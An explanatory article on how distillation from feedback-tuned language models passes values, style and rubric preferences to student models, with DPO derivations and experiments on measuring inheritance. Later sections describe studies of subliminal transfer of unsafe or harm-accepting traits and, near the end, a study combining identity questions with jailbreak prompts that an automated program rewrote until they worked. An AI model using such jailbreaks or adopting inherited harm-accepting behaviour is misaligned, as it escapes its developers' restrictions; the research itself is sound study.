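# How distillation from feedback-tuned models transmits preferences to other models

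## Feedback tuning and distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs, probabilities or judgments of another, the teacher. Engineers first used it to shrink large neural networks into small ones that cost less to run. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, now use it throughout the later stages of training, often with a teacher that has already been tuned to give answers people like. Along with its skills, such a teacher has habits, which may include giving cautious advice or writing long answers with headings. Whether the student picks up those habits depends on how both the teacher's feedback tuning and the distillation work.

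### From base model to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text, and it writes by drawing one token, appending it and repeating. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it continues a prompt instead of answering it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and an amendment about plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

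The standard method for getting from the first behaviour to the second dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token, using the same prediction objective as before. This teaches the model what an answer looks like, but each example gives it only one text to imitate and no information about how that text compares with others.

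Comparisons come next. People, or another model, read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use a large collection of these marks to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The Bradley–Terry model usually supplies the link between the numbers and the marks:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

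Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers, and only the difference between them matters. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a predicted chance of about 73% of winning the comparison, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a chance of about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make these predictions fit the marks as closely as possible. The fit is never perfect, because the feedback is noisy, subjective and heterogeneous, as the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026; it shares its main title with Lambert's book) describes it.

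Reinforcement learning (RL) then uses the reward to train the model. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because the reward only approximates what people want and optimizing it too much produces answers that score well but read badly.

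Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the marked pairs without a separate reward model, which works because a formula ties the reward to the model's own probabilities. For each pair, DPO measures how far the probability of each answer has moved from its value in a frozen copy of the starting model. It then widens the gap between the two movements in favor of the better answer, and the training objective depends only on this gap. Lambert notes that in practice DPO lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers the worse one further.

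A feedback-tuned model is one further trained, using RL or DPO, on human or AI judgments of which answers are better. Large-scale use of AI judgments began with Anthropic's Constitutional AI in 2022, in which a model chose between two answers based on a written principle. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but a lot of bias. Human annotators disagree, so their quirks partly cancel out, but a single model applies the same quirk to every pair it labels, and a model trained on those labels learns the quirk as if it were a real difference in quality.

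### What counts as a model's preference

Lambert also asks two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and prints both results. Unlike a question about who is president, this request has no single right answer, but a reader may well prefer one poem, and a developer can train a model on that preference.

A model's preference is a stable tendency to produce one kind of acceptable answer rather than another, or to rate it more highly. Suppose a user asks whether to accept a new job that pays 20% more but is a day's travel from their ageing parents, and the model recommends staying near the parents in 80 of 100 sampled answers. If it still leans that way when the user rewords the question or mentions the parents before the pay, it has a preference for family over income. If the lean disappears when the two considerations are swapped, the model was responding to their order in the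 prompt, and the 80 answers are weak evidence of a preference for family.

A model's preferences are distinct from its capabilities and its factual knowledge. A model that writes 600 words by default but can give a good 50-word answer on request prefers length, whereas one that cannot keep to 50 words lacks a skill. A model that misstates the notice period in an employment contract has made a factual error. These distinctions matter in distillation because a student can acquire one of these traits from its teacher without the others. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites 2023 work by Gudibande and colleagues in which students closely imitated a teacher's answer style but fell short of its competence.

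The definition covers how often a model produces certain answers and how it scores them, both of which an observer can establish by counting. It also implies nothing about conscious desire.

Three kinds of preference matter for inheritance: values, style and rubric choices. Values are the considerations that an answer puts first, such as income or family in the case of the job offer. (In reinforcement learning, "value" also means a numerical estimate of future reward.) Style covers length, tone and layout. Two models can give the same advice about the job, one in a blunt sentence and the other in a warm page of bullet points. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer, and a model that writes one has to choose the criteria and their weights.

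### Where distillation comes from

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and credited Rich Caruana and collaborators with an earlier version of the idea. Averaging the predictions of many networks gives better results than using any one of them, but running them all for many users is difficult. Hinton and colleagues trained one small network to match the predictions of the whole collection.

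The student learns to match the probabilities a trained network gives to every class, whereas an ordinary label for a photograph gives only the right class. The relative sizes of the small probabilities on wrong classes show which things the network treats as alike. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one much larger than it gives "carrot". To give these small probabilities more influence on the student's training, they softened the probabilities with a setting called temperature, which shrinks the differences between likely and unlikely classes.

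On a standard test of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the normal way, but 74 when it also had to match the large network's softened probabilities. They then removed every image of a 3 from the small network's training set. After they corrected its bias against that digit, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, though they chose the correction using test performance, which inflates the figure somewhat. Its knowledge of the shape must have come from the probabilities of "3" that the large network had assigned to images of other digits.

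For a language model, the classes are tokens, and an answer is a long series of classifications. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities at every position requires access to those probabilities. In 2016, Kim and Rush used a simpler method in which the teacher generates a complete output and the student trains on it as though a person had written it. Most people who talk about distilling a language model today mean something like this, training a weaker model on a stronger model's output.

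### Four routes from teacher to student

A student can be trained on the teacher's written answers. Suppose the teacher answers the question about the job offer with a sympathetic opening line, a bulleted list of considerations and a suggestion to talk to the parents before deciding. SFT raises the probability of every token in that answer, so the student is trained on the bullets, the sympathy and the advice alike. A single answer doesn't show which of these the teacher would repeat on a second attempt and which came up by chance, but a large set of answers will. *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method needs no access to the teacher's internals and works between models of different design. The paper compared 15 teachers on mathematics problems and found that the strongest model was not always the best teacher. Choosing a teacher by how well its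 answers suited the student improved results by up to 7.4% over choosing the top performer.

**Token probabilities.** Now suppose the teacher has written "Before you decide," and assigns 50% to "talk" as the next word, 20% to "consider", 10% to "ask" and almost nothing to "sign". The student receives the whole distribution, at this position and every other. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities lie:

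$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q(k) \log \frac{q(k)}{p(k)}$$

Here $q(k)$ is the teacher's probability for token $k$ and $p(k)$ is the student's, and the sum is zero only when the two models assign the same probability to every token. A single written answer would have shown the student "talk" but not that "consider" was a serious alternative. This method requires the developer to have access to the teacher's probabilities, and the two models usually have to divide text into tokens in the same way.

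**Judgments between answers.** Here the teacher acts as a judge, a model that scores or compares other models' answers. Given two drafts, one telling the user to take the money and one suggesting a talk with the parents, it marks the second as better. The student is trained on this ordering, either directly through DPO or through a reward model. The drafts can come from any source, so the student need not be trained on the teacher's wording. UltraFeedback, by Lambert's account the first prominent dataset of this kind, helped make DPO popular. Some developers have since stopped using a judge. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly released models, took the preferred answers from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. The larger model's answer is automatically preferred, and the student is trained on that model's writing as well as the ordering.

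**Rubrics.** The teacher can also list what a good answer should contain. For the job offer, it might list "addresses the effect on the parents" with a weight of 5, "asks about savings and debts" with a weight of 3, and "tells the user what to do" with a penalty of 2. The student then writes answers, a judge scores them against the list, and RL pushes the student toward higher scores. The student receives only the score and may never see the criteria, but if the teacher had left out the parents, different advice would have been rewarded. Lambert reproduces a prompt that developers use to have models write such rubrics for science. It specifies 7 to 20 items, with weights from 1 to 5 for merits and −1 or −2 for common mistakes, but the model chooses the items.

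### When the teacher scores the student's own text

A student trained only on the teacher's answers learns to continue the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. If it opens with something the teacher would never write, it is in a situation its training did not cover, and further errors become more likely. Older work on imitation learning shows that, in the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the sequence length. Correcting the learner on sequences it produces itself can reduce this to growth in proportion to the length. Lambert treats the result as an analogy for language models, not a guarantee, because its assumptions do not fit them cleanly.

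On-policy distillation applies this remedy. The student writes an answer, and the teacher scores each token of it. In the common version the score for a token is

$$\log \pi_T(\text{token}) - \log \pi_S(\text{token}),$$

where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give the token after the same preceding text. Say the student begins its advice on the job with "Take", to which it gave a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives 0.05. The score is about −2.1, and the update makes that opening less likely. Later words in the same sentence may score close to zero, since the teacher too finds them natural once "Take" stands on the page.

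*On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows the effect on a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the words that began mistaken lines of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text. Ordinary RL would have given the whole attempt a single score. The post also lists tone and output format among the things a developer might want to transfer this way, so the method is not limited to reasoning skills.

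The teacher also has difficulty here, because it must judge text it would not have written. Song and Zheng cite a finding that, in mathematics, a teacher continuing a student's solution becomes less accurate as the student's part gets longer.

Large developers now combine the methods. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training smaller models for images and text in two phases. The student first undergoes SFT on answers from teachers, then learns to match the teacher's probabilities on text the student wrote. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes distilling more than ten specialist teachers into one student. DeepSeek trained a separate expert for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, with its own fine-tuning and RL. During distillation, the company compares probabilities over the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, because it found that scoring only the token the student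 chose made training unstable.

### Why developers distil

One reason to distill is to save computation, both in running a smaller model and in training it. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of improving the same 8-billion-parameter model, which started at 55.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems. RL raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800 hours.

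Human labels are scarce and slow to collect. They are also expensive. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. With model labels, a small team can afford a feedback dataset, and many teams can get their labels from the same few teacher models.

A tuned teacher can also supply what the student's data lack. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, trained students on up to 939,000 prompts with answers, with and without distillation from a larger model trained on the same data. Distillation helped by up to five percentage points when there were only 10,000 examples. With the full set it gave no advantage, and students averaged 51.5 over five benchmarks with distillation and 51.6 without. They then used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct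 as the teacher, which Meta had tuned with human feedback on much broader data, and the student's average rose by about four points. The benchmarks cover reasoning, scientific knowledge and instruction following, so they show a gain in capability but don't test whether the student also picked up the new teacher's values or tone.

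## Why copying a tuned model copies its preferences

Under idealised conditions, a short derivation gives the exact relation between the reward used in feedback tuning and the tuned model's probabilities. This relation explains how a student model can acquire a preference without access to the reward behind it.

### Recovering the reward from the probabilities

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ an answer and $r(x,y)$ the answer's reward. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before reward training. Training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

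$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward, and the second is the penalty for drifting from the reference. $\beta$ scales this penalty, so the reward dominates when $\beta$ is small.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. Adding probability to an answer earns its reward but costs $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, plus an amount that is the same for every answer. Reward minus cost must therefore be equal across all answers to the prompt, or a shift would still pay. Solving for $\pi$ gives

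$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as an exponential tilt of the original model. Two answers with equal rewards keep the odds they had in the reference.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula round:

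$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. Anyone who has the tuned model and its reference can work out which of two answers the reward favoured, and by how much if they also know $\beta$. Losing the last term does not matter, because Rafailov and colleagues proved that two rewards predict the same comparisons and produce the same tuned model if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

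Suppose a reference model answers a question with a plain paragraph half the time and a bulleted list the other half. The reward favours bullets by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of bullets by $e^{1/0.5}$, or about 7.4, so the tuned model uses bullets about 88% of the time. The calculation also works in reverse. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, and multiplying that by $\beta$ recovers the reward difference of 1.

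Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, express the same optimum in terms of the raters' preferences. The tuned model's odds of giving one response over another equal the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. A reward difference of 1 corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons, so if the reference model favors neither response, tuning with $\beta$ at 0.5 turns the raters' 73% preference into an 88% preference in the model. With $\beta$ at 1, the model's preference would match the raters' 73%, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 it would exceed 99.9%.

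### Copying the teacher or only its reward

A student that matches this teacher's probabilities will also use bullets 88% of the time, whether it began at 5% or 95%. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that matching a teacher on the student's own text is equivalent to reinforcement learning with $\beta = 1$ and a reward of $\log(\pi_T/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ can be any model, because it cancels. If $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the student's starting model, the reward favours bullets by 2 for a student that starts at 50% and by about 2.85 for one that starts at 30%, which exactly offsets the lower starting point.

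Training the student that starts at 30% on the original reward, with the original $\beta$ of 0.5, raises its odds of using bullets from 0.43 to 3.2, a probability of about 76%. The reward and the penalty are the same as the teacher's, but the habit is weaker because the result also depends on where the student started.

A student that copies the teacher's probabilities also copies whatever the teacher's reference already favoured. The reference in the example was neutral, but real ones are not. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared Meta's Llama models with Google's Gemma models on prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The instruction-tuned Llama models leaned toward "Freedom" and the Gemma models toward "Love". The base models already showed the wider pattern, in which Llama favoured words about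 individual achievement and Gemma favoured words about relationships. A student that matched a tuned Gemma model would take on this lean even if no rater had rewarded it.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of copying. Before distillation, the student scored 56.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems. The teacher was a smaller model whose score had risen from 28.5% to 51.3% through reinforcement learning. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities lowered its score to about 50%. Training it instead on the log-ratio between the teacher after and before reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the student's own starting point, raised its score to 63.1%. The teacher was rewarded for correct answers rather than preferred ones, but the algebra is the same.

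A developer can also push the student past the teacher by multiplying the log-ratio by more than 1. With a factor of 1.5 and the original reference, the bullets student would reach 95%. Yang and colleagues used such factors to make students better than their teachers at mathematics and coding. Stronger settings also changed style by making answers longer, as Fang, Wang and Pei (2026) note in *D²-OPD*. Yang and colleagues attributed this partly to a bias toward length in the implied reward. Fang and colleagues suggest that answers also grow longer because the multiplication inflates the probability of tokens the teacher would rarely use, and they cap how far the target may move from the teacher.

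### What each route carries

If a teacher uses bullets in 88% of its answers, a sample of 100 will have about 88 with bullets, give or take three, and SFT on a large set of samples moves the student toward the same share. Full probabilities give the 88% directly. They also help with rare habits, since a small set of samples may not include a phrase the teacher uses once in a thousand answers. *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (2023) shows that, with $S$ distinct situations, $A$ possible responses in each and $n$ examples, the student's error shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{SA/n}$ with samples alone and as $S/n$ with full probabilities. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many examples with samples alone, but only about ten times as many with full probabilities.

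In practice, developers often shorten the list of probabilities. Feng and colleagues compare the two models only on the tokens the student rates most likely at each position. An expression the student would hardly ever use then gets no signal, even if the teacher gives it a high probability.

Each pairwise label records which answer the judge preferred, and many labels together show how consistent that preference is. If a judge prefers the bulleted answer in 73% of pairs, DPO with $\beta$ at 0.5 raises the student's rate of bulleted answers from 30% to the same 76% as before. If the judge prefers it every time, even only slightly, the optimum puts all the probability on bullets. AI judges are less noisy than people, so their labels come closer to this extreme. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) tries to prevent this loss of information by training the student on the teacher's probabilities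 over all possible rankings, which convey the teacher's confidence as well as its order of preference.

Other developers use no judge and label the teacher's answer as the winner over the student's. *daDPO* (2025) notes that this assumes the teacher is optimal. Suppose the teacher uses bullets 88% of the time and the student 30%. Among pairs that differ in format, the bulleted answer wins about 95% of the time because that is how often it comes from the teacher. These labels reflect the gap between the two models rather than the raters' 73%. By Chen and colleagues' formula, DPO on such pairs brings the student to exactly 88% if $\beta$ is 1, but to 99% if $\beta$ is 0.5. The distillation method therefore affects how strongly the student inherits a habit, and measurements of preference leakage also differ between SFT and DPO.

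### How selecting top answers hardens a preference

Many developers generate several drafts and keep only the best. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the most common way to build preference pairs is to sample several responses from one model and have a person, a reward model or a judge choose the preferred and dispreferred ones. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) applies this method to a dialogue system by resampling the system's lowest-scoring turns, pairing the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest, and training on the pairs with DPO.

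When only the top-scoring draft is kept, the size of the scorer's preference doesn't matter. Suppose drafts differ only in format and the scorer rates bulleted drafts higher, whether by 1 or by 0.01. A plain answer then wins only if every draft is plain. If half of all drafts have bullets, the winner has them 75% of the time with two drafts, 94% with four and 99.6% with eight. *BOND* (2024) derives the exact distribution of the winning answer for any reward that ranks all answers without ties. Real drafts also differ in accuracy and clarity, so a good plain answer will often beat a poor bulleted one, and the habit of using bullets strengthens more slowly than these figures suggest.

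Repeated rounds of weaker selection can also amplify a preference. Suppose a selector draws from a large pool of answers with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r is the reward, the model trains on the selected answers, and the next round starts from the new model. If answers with bullets have a reward 1 higher than answers without them, each round multiplies the odds of bullets by about 2.7. Their share rises from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% over four rounds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves more generally that when a model trains repeatedly on selected samples of its own output, the average reward rises, its variance goes to zero, and the model converges on the answers with the highest reward. Repeated selection can also narrow a mixture of opinions to the ones the selector favors.

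### Where real training departs from the theory

The derivation assumes a teacher at the optimum, but real teachers are far from it. Chen and colleagues measured how often four openly released tuned models gave the higher probability to the answer that raters had preferred. Perfect training would typically have produced figures between 73% and 99%, but the models scored between 40% and 54%. Length explains some of this gap, because longer answers have lower total probability and raters often prefer them, but adjusting for length still left the models at 53% or 54%. Chen and colleagues also found that when the reference model ranks two answers in the wrong order, DPO rarely corrects it.

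A teacher's habit may be stronger or weaker than the formula predicts, partly because of the training algorithms. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) showed that a common way of applying the drift penalty, popularised by the reinforcement learning method GRPO, produces biased updates and so does not optimise the intended objective. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when $\beta$ is small and the model cannot represent the true optimum, training pushes the model toward giving a single acceptable answer almost every time.

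A student that matches its teacher also copies habits that came from faulty training. If the teacher uses bullets 95% of the time, the student will too. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) points out that any tuned model is the exact optimum for the reward defined by its own log-ratio. That reward may differ from the one the developers used or the raters had in mind, so the student inherits the preferences the teacher actually shows, including those its training produced by accident.

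The implied reward is also hard to interpret. Christian and colleagues found that raw log-ratios give extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would produce, because one tiny probability can be a thousand times another. They had to weight each ratio by how often the models use the token. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, used the same data to train two kinds of reward model, one that scores answers by their probabilities and one that uses a separate scoring layer. The probability-based models were less accurate at ranking paraphrased or translated answers because they relied more on particular words. A student model may likewise learn to prefer the teacher's phrases without learning the judgment behind them.

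Another assumption is that the student matches the teacher everywhere, but training covers a limited set of prompts. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) emphasises that in on-policy distillation, the teacher gives guidance only on text the student writes. If the student never starts a list, it won't learn how the teacher would continue one. A similar problem affects preference pairs. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), DPO on a teacher's correct and incorrect answers did worse than SFT for the students that initially assigned the lowest probability to the correct answers. A round of SFT before DPO fixed this.

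Where the training data provide little guidance, the student's preferences come from its own base model. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data, and the difference in values between the two families persisted. This is evidence that a student does not fully adopt its teacher's preferences, at least when it learns from judgments.

Small students also have limited capacity. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when a model cannot represent the preferences in its data, DPO can reverse some of them and even lower the average reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers in which DPO leaves the model unchanged, however large the reward, while reinforcement learning on the same reward can nearly eliminate the worst answer. Learning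 to use bullets everywhere probably takes little capacity. Learning to use them for instructions but not for condolences takes more, so a small student may well learn a cruder version of its teacher's preferences.

### Distilling preferences on purpose

Some developers deliberately train a small model to have a larger one's preferences. *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (2025) introduced ADPA, which compares a teacher before and after DPO and trains the student to favor the tokens that DPO made more likely. The comparison is the log-ratio from the derivation, applied one token at a time.

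Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, transfer the teacher's value function, where "value" has its technical sense of expected future reward. Their starting point is that a pairwise label gives the winner but not the margin. They build on *From r to Q* (2024), which extended the reward identity from whole answers to single tokens. On that view, the raw scores a DPO-trained model gives to possible next tokens, written $Q(s,a)$ for token $a$ after text $s$, estimate how good each continuation is. The value of an unfinished answer is then

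$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}\right),$$

which is high when many promising continuations are available. For every token, the method adds an extra reward equal to the value after the token minus the value before it.

Over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the value at the end minus the value at the start. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that extra rewards of this form do not change which policy is best, so the teacher should guide the student without overriding the labels. But the theorem requires every finished answer to have the same value. In Kwon and colleagues' training loss, the two finished answers generally have different values, and the teacher contributes only that difference, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply.

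In their main experiment the teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the student a 1-billion-parameter one. GPT-4o mini graded their answers on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions:

| Model | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Teacher, after DPO | 5.74 |
| Student, SFT only | 3.56 |
| Student, matching the teacher's probabilities | 3.46 |
| Student, DPO | 3.70 |
| Student, ADPA | 3.73 |
| Student, DPO with the teacher's value function | 3.97 |

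Matching probabilities left the student slightly worse than SFT alone did, which fits the concern about capacity. Adding the value function closed about 13% of the gap between the DPO student and the teacher.

The evidence that the student took on the teacher's preferences is weaker than the evidence that it wrote better answers. The new method reduced the distance between the two models' value functions by about 3%, from 1.245 for the ordinary DPO student to 1.202. Kwon and colleagues also tested whether the teacher's value signal could identify the answer that people had preferred. It did so in 25.8% of cases, against 19.6% for the log-probabilities, but choosing at random between two answers would be right about half the time.

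## How inheritance is measured

A student has inherited a preference from its teacher if it would not have that preference, or would have it less, had the teacher lacked it. The two may share a preference for other reasons, such as training on the same web pages or the same human ratings. A student may also write better answers after distillation without taking on its teacher's preferences.

Inheritance is defined counterfactually, so testing for it directly means changing only the teacher's preference, repeating the distillation and checking whether the student changes. The prompts, number of examples, student's starting weights and training settings stay the same. If a student recommends staying near ageing parents equally often whether its teacher favours income or family, it did not inherit the preference for family, even if it closely matches the teacher that favours family.

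### From paired teachers to mere resemblance

The strongest design uses two teachers with opposite preferences, built from one model in the same way. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used 22 short scenarios, each ending in a decision, to train one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people for the sake of its task and another to avoid the risk. In a separate test of such decisions, the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm 24.9% of the time and the harm-avoiding teacher did so 56.3% of the time.

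Both teachers then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, so that both sets of training data covered the same questions. A Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm in 58.7% of cases, compared with 31.0% for a student of the harm-accepting teacher. With Granite-4.1-8B as the student, the gap was 23.5 percentage points. When Tang and Yen built the teachers from a Mistral model instead, the Granite students barely differed.

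Because both teachers go through the same kind of training, side effects such as shorter answers should reach both students and cancel out when the students are compared. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the same design with teachers that side with opposing demographic groups. They call the difference between the students the preference gap.

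Researchers need a neutral teacher for comparison to tell which of two teachers caused a gap between their students. Tang and Yen also tried on-policy distillation, where the teachers only scored the students' own text. The Qwen student avoided harm 28.4% of the time under the harm-accepting teacher, 35.8% under the harm-avoiding one, and 35.5% under the unmodified one, so almost the whole gap came from the harm-accepting teacher.

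When only one teacher has the trait, researchers compare its student with a control student taught by a neutral teacher. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) uses a "placebo teacher" for this and applies the same word filter to the control runs. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the neutral teacher generates data by the same procedure, without the step that induces the trait.

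An unmodified base model can be a poor control. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), the biased teachers wrote plans of about 9 to 14 words, while the base model wrote about 65. A biased teacher's student might behave differently just because it had learned to be brief. Control teachers that wrote in the same short form ruled this out, since their students stayed near the baseline in multi-turn conversations. But the data filter removed 39% to 84% of the biased teachers' outputs and almost none of the controls'. The biased teachers' remaining data covered only 22 to 52 of the original 60 prompts, so their students also trained on a different set of prompts from the control students.

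A before-and-after comparison has no control student, so it counts changes that any teacher would have caused as effects of the teacher's preference. The problem is worst when the student starts as a base model, which has not yet learned to answer questions, so its starting score may be a poor measure of what it prefers.

Resemblance between two released models is the weakest evidence of inheritance. The models usually differ in starting weights, data and training methods, and nobody has varied the supposed teacher's preference.

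### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio is the share of a teacher's trait that appears in its student, after subtracting what a control student shows:

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{s_1 - s_0}{t_1 - t_0}$$

Here $t_1$ is the rate of the behaviour in the teacher with the trait, $t_0$ is the rate in the same teacher without it, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the rates in their respective students.

Suppose a teacher recommends staying near the parents in 80% of its answers, and the same teacher without the trait does so in 20%. The first teacher's student does so in 50% of its answers, and the second teacher's student in 30%. Dividing the 20-point difference between the students by the 60-point difference between the teachers gives a ratio of 0.33. Before training, the student made this recommendation in 10% of its answers, so a before-and-after calculation gives 40/60, or 0.67. This doubles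 the apparent inheritance because it includes the 20-point rise that also occurred in the neutral teacher's student.

With opposite teachers, the same formula divides the gap between the students by the gap between the teachers. Tang and Yen's teachers differed by 31.4 points. The ratio was 0.88 for the Qwen students trained on written answers and 0.75 for the Granite students. When the teachers only scored tokens, the ratios were 0.24 for Qwen and 0.29 for Granite.

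The ratio becomes unreliable when the teachers differ only slightly. Tang and Yen's harm-avoiding teacher scored only 5.7 points above the unmodified one. On the same measure, the Qwen student scored 0.3 points above the student of the unmodified teacher, and the Granite student scored 3.0 points above. The resulting ratios, 0.05 and 0.52, differ tenfold because of a behavioural difference of less than three percentage points.

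Chance variation between training runs adds to the problem. *A balloon effect* (2026) measures transfer as the difference between the two students of a teacher pair. The researchers resampled the training data to remove one statistical difference between the teachers, and transfer was then 104% of its earlier value. Resampling on an unrelated quantity instead gave 83%, but the two results were statistically indistinguishable.

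The units also affect how a result should be read. Some experiments measure how much more probability the student assigns to one word than another, which can detect shifts too small to notice in its answers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a transfer of 0.035 on such a scale and explains that this shift multiplies the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 1.07. A student that had been evenly split between the names would now choose the favoured one about 51.7% of the time.

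A test can also miss inheritance by measuring the wrong trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures every student on many traits and finds that a student sometimes moves further on a trait related to its teacher's than on the teacher's own. Tang and Yen's students differed in how they weighed harm against a task, but showed no consistent difference in how often they complied with harmful requests.

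### Asking a model who made it

Companies often do not disclose whose answers they trained on, and outsiders cannot rerun the training with a different teacher. Researchers can instead look for traces of the teacher's identity. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined questions such as "Which team or company developed you?" with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. A program kept and rewrote the prompts that worked. GPT-4o mini then compared the answers with known facts about each model. The loose score counts any contradiction, while the strict score counts only false claims to be another known model. The hard score also excludes cases where the prompt contained words related to identity.

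DeepSeek-V3 scored 34% on the loose measure, 25% on the strict one and 7% on the hard one. GLM-4-Plus and Qwen-Max also produced many suspicious answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao produced almost none. References to Claude made up 32% of Qwen-Max's strict cases.

Lee and colleagues read high scores as signs of heavy distillation, but some of their results point to other causes. The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B had a strict score of 20.8% and the instruction-tuned version 0.1%, from which they conclude that base models are more distilled. A simpler explanation is that later training taught the model its own name, since this training starts from the base model and does not undo what the model learned from earlier data. Microsoft relied heavily on GPT output to train Phi-4, yet Phi-4 did not have the highest score and mostly named Microsoft, or Microsoft together with OpenAI, as its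 developer.

False names can also come from the web, because public pages contain a lot of chatbot output. A model trained on many of ChatGPT's self-introductions may reproduce one even if its developer never tried to distil ChatGPT. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) gives a similar explanation for models that offer links to another company's service. Some answers are invented. When Lee and colleagues asked who had developed "PersonGPT", a name that models had made up during the jailbreaks, the Llama, Gemini and GPT models gave an answer.

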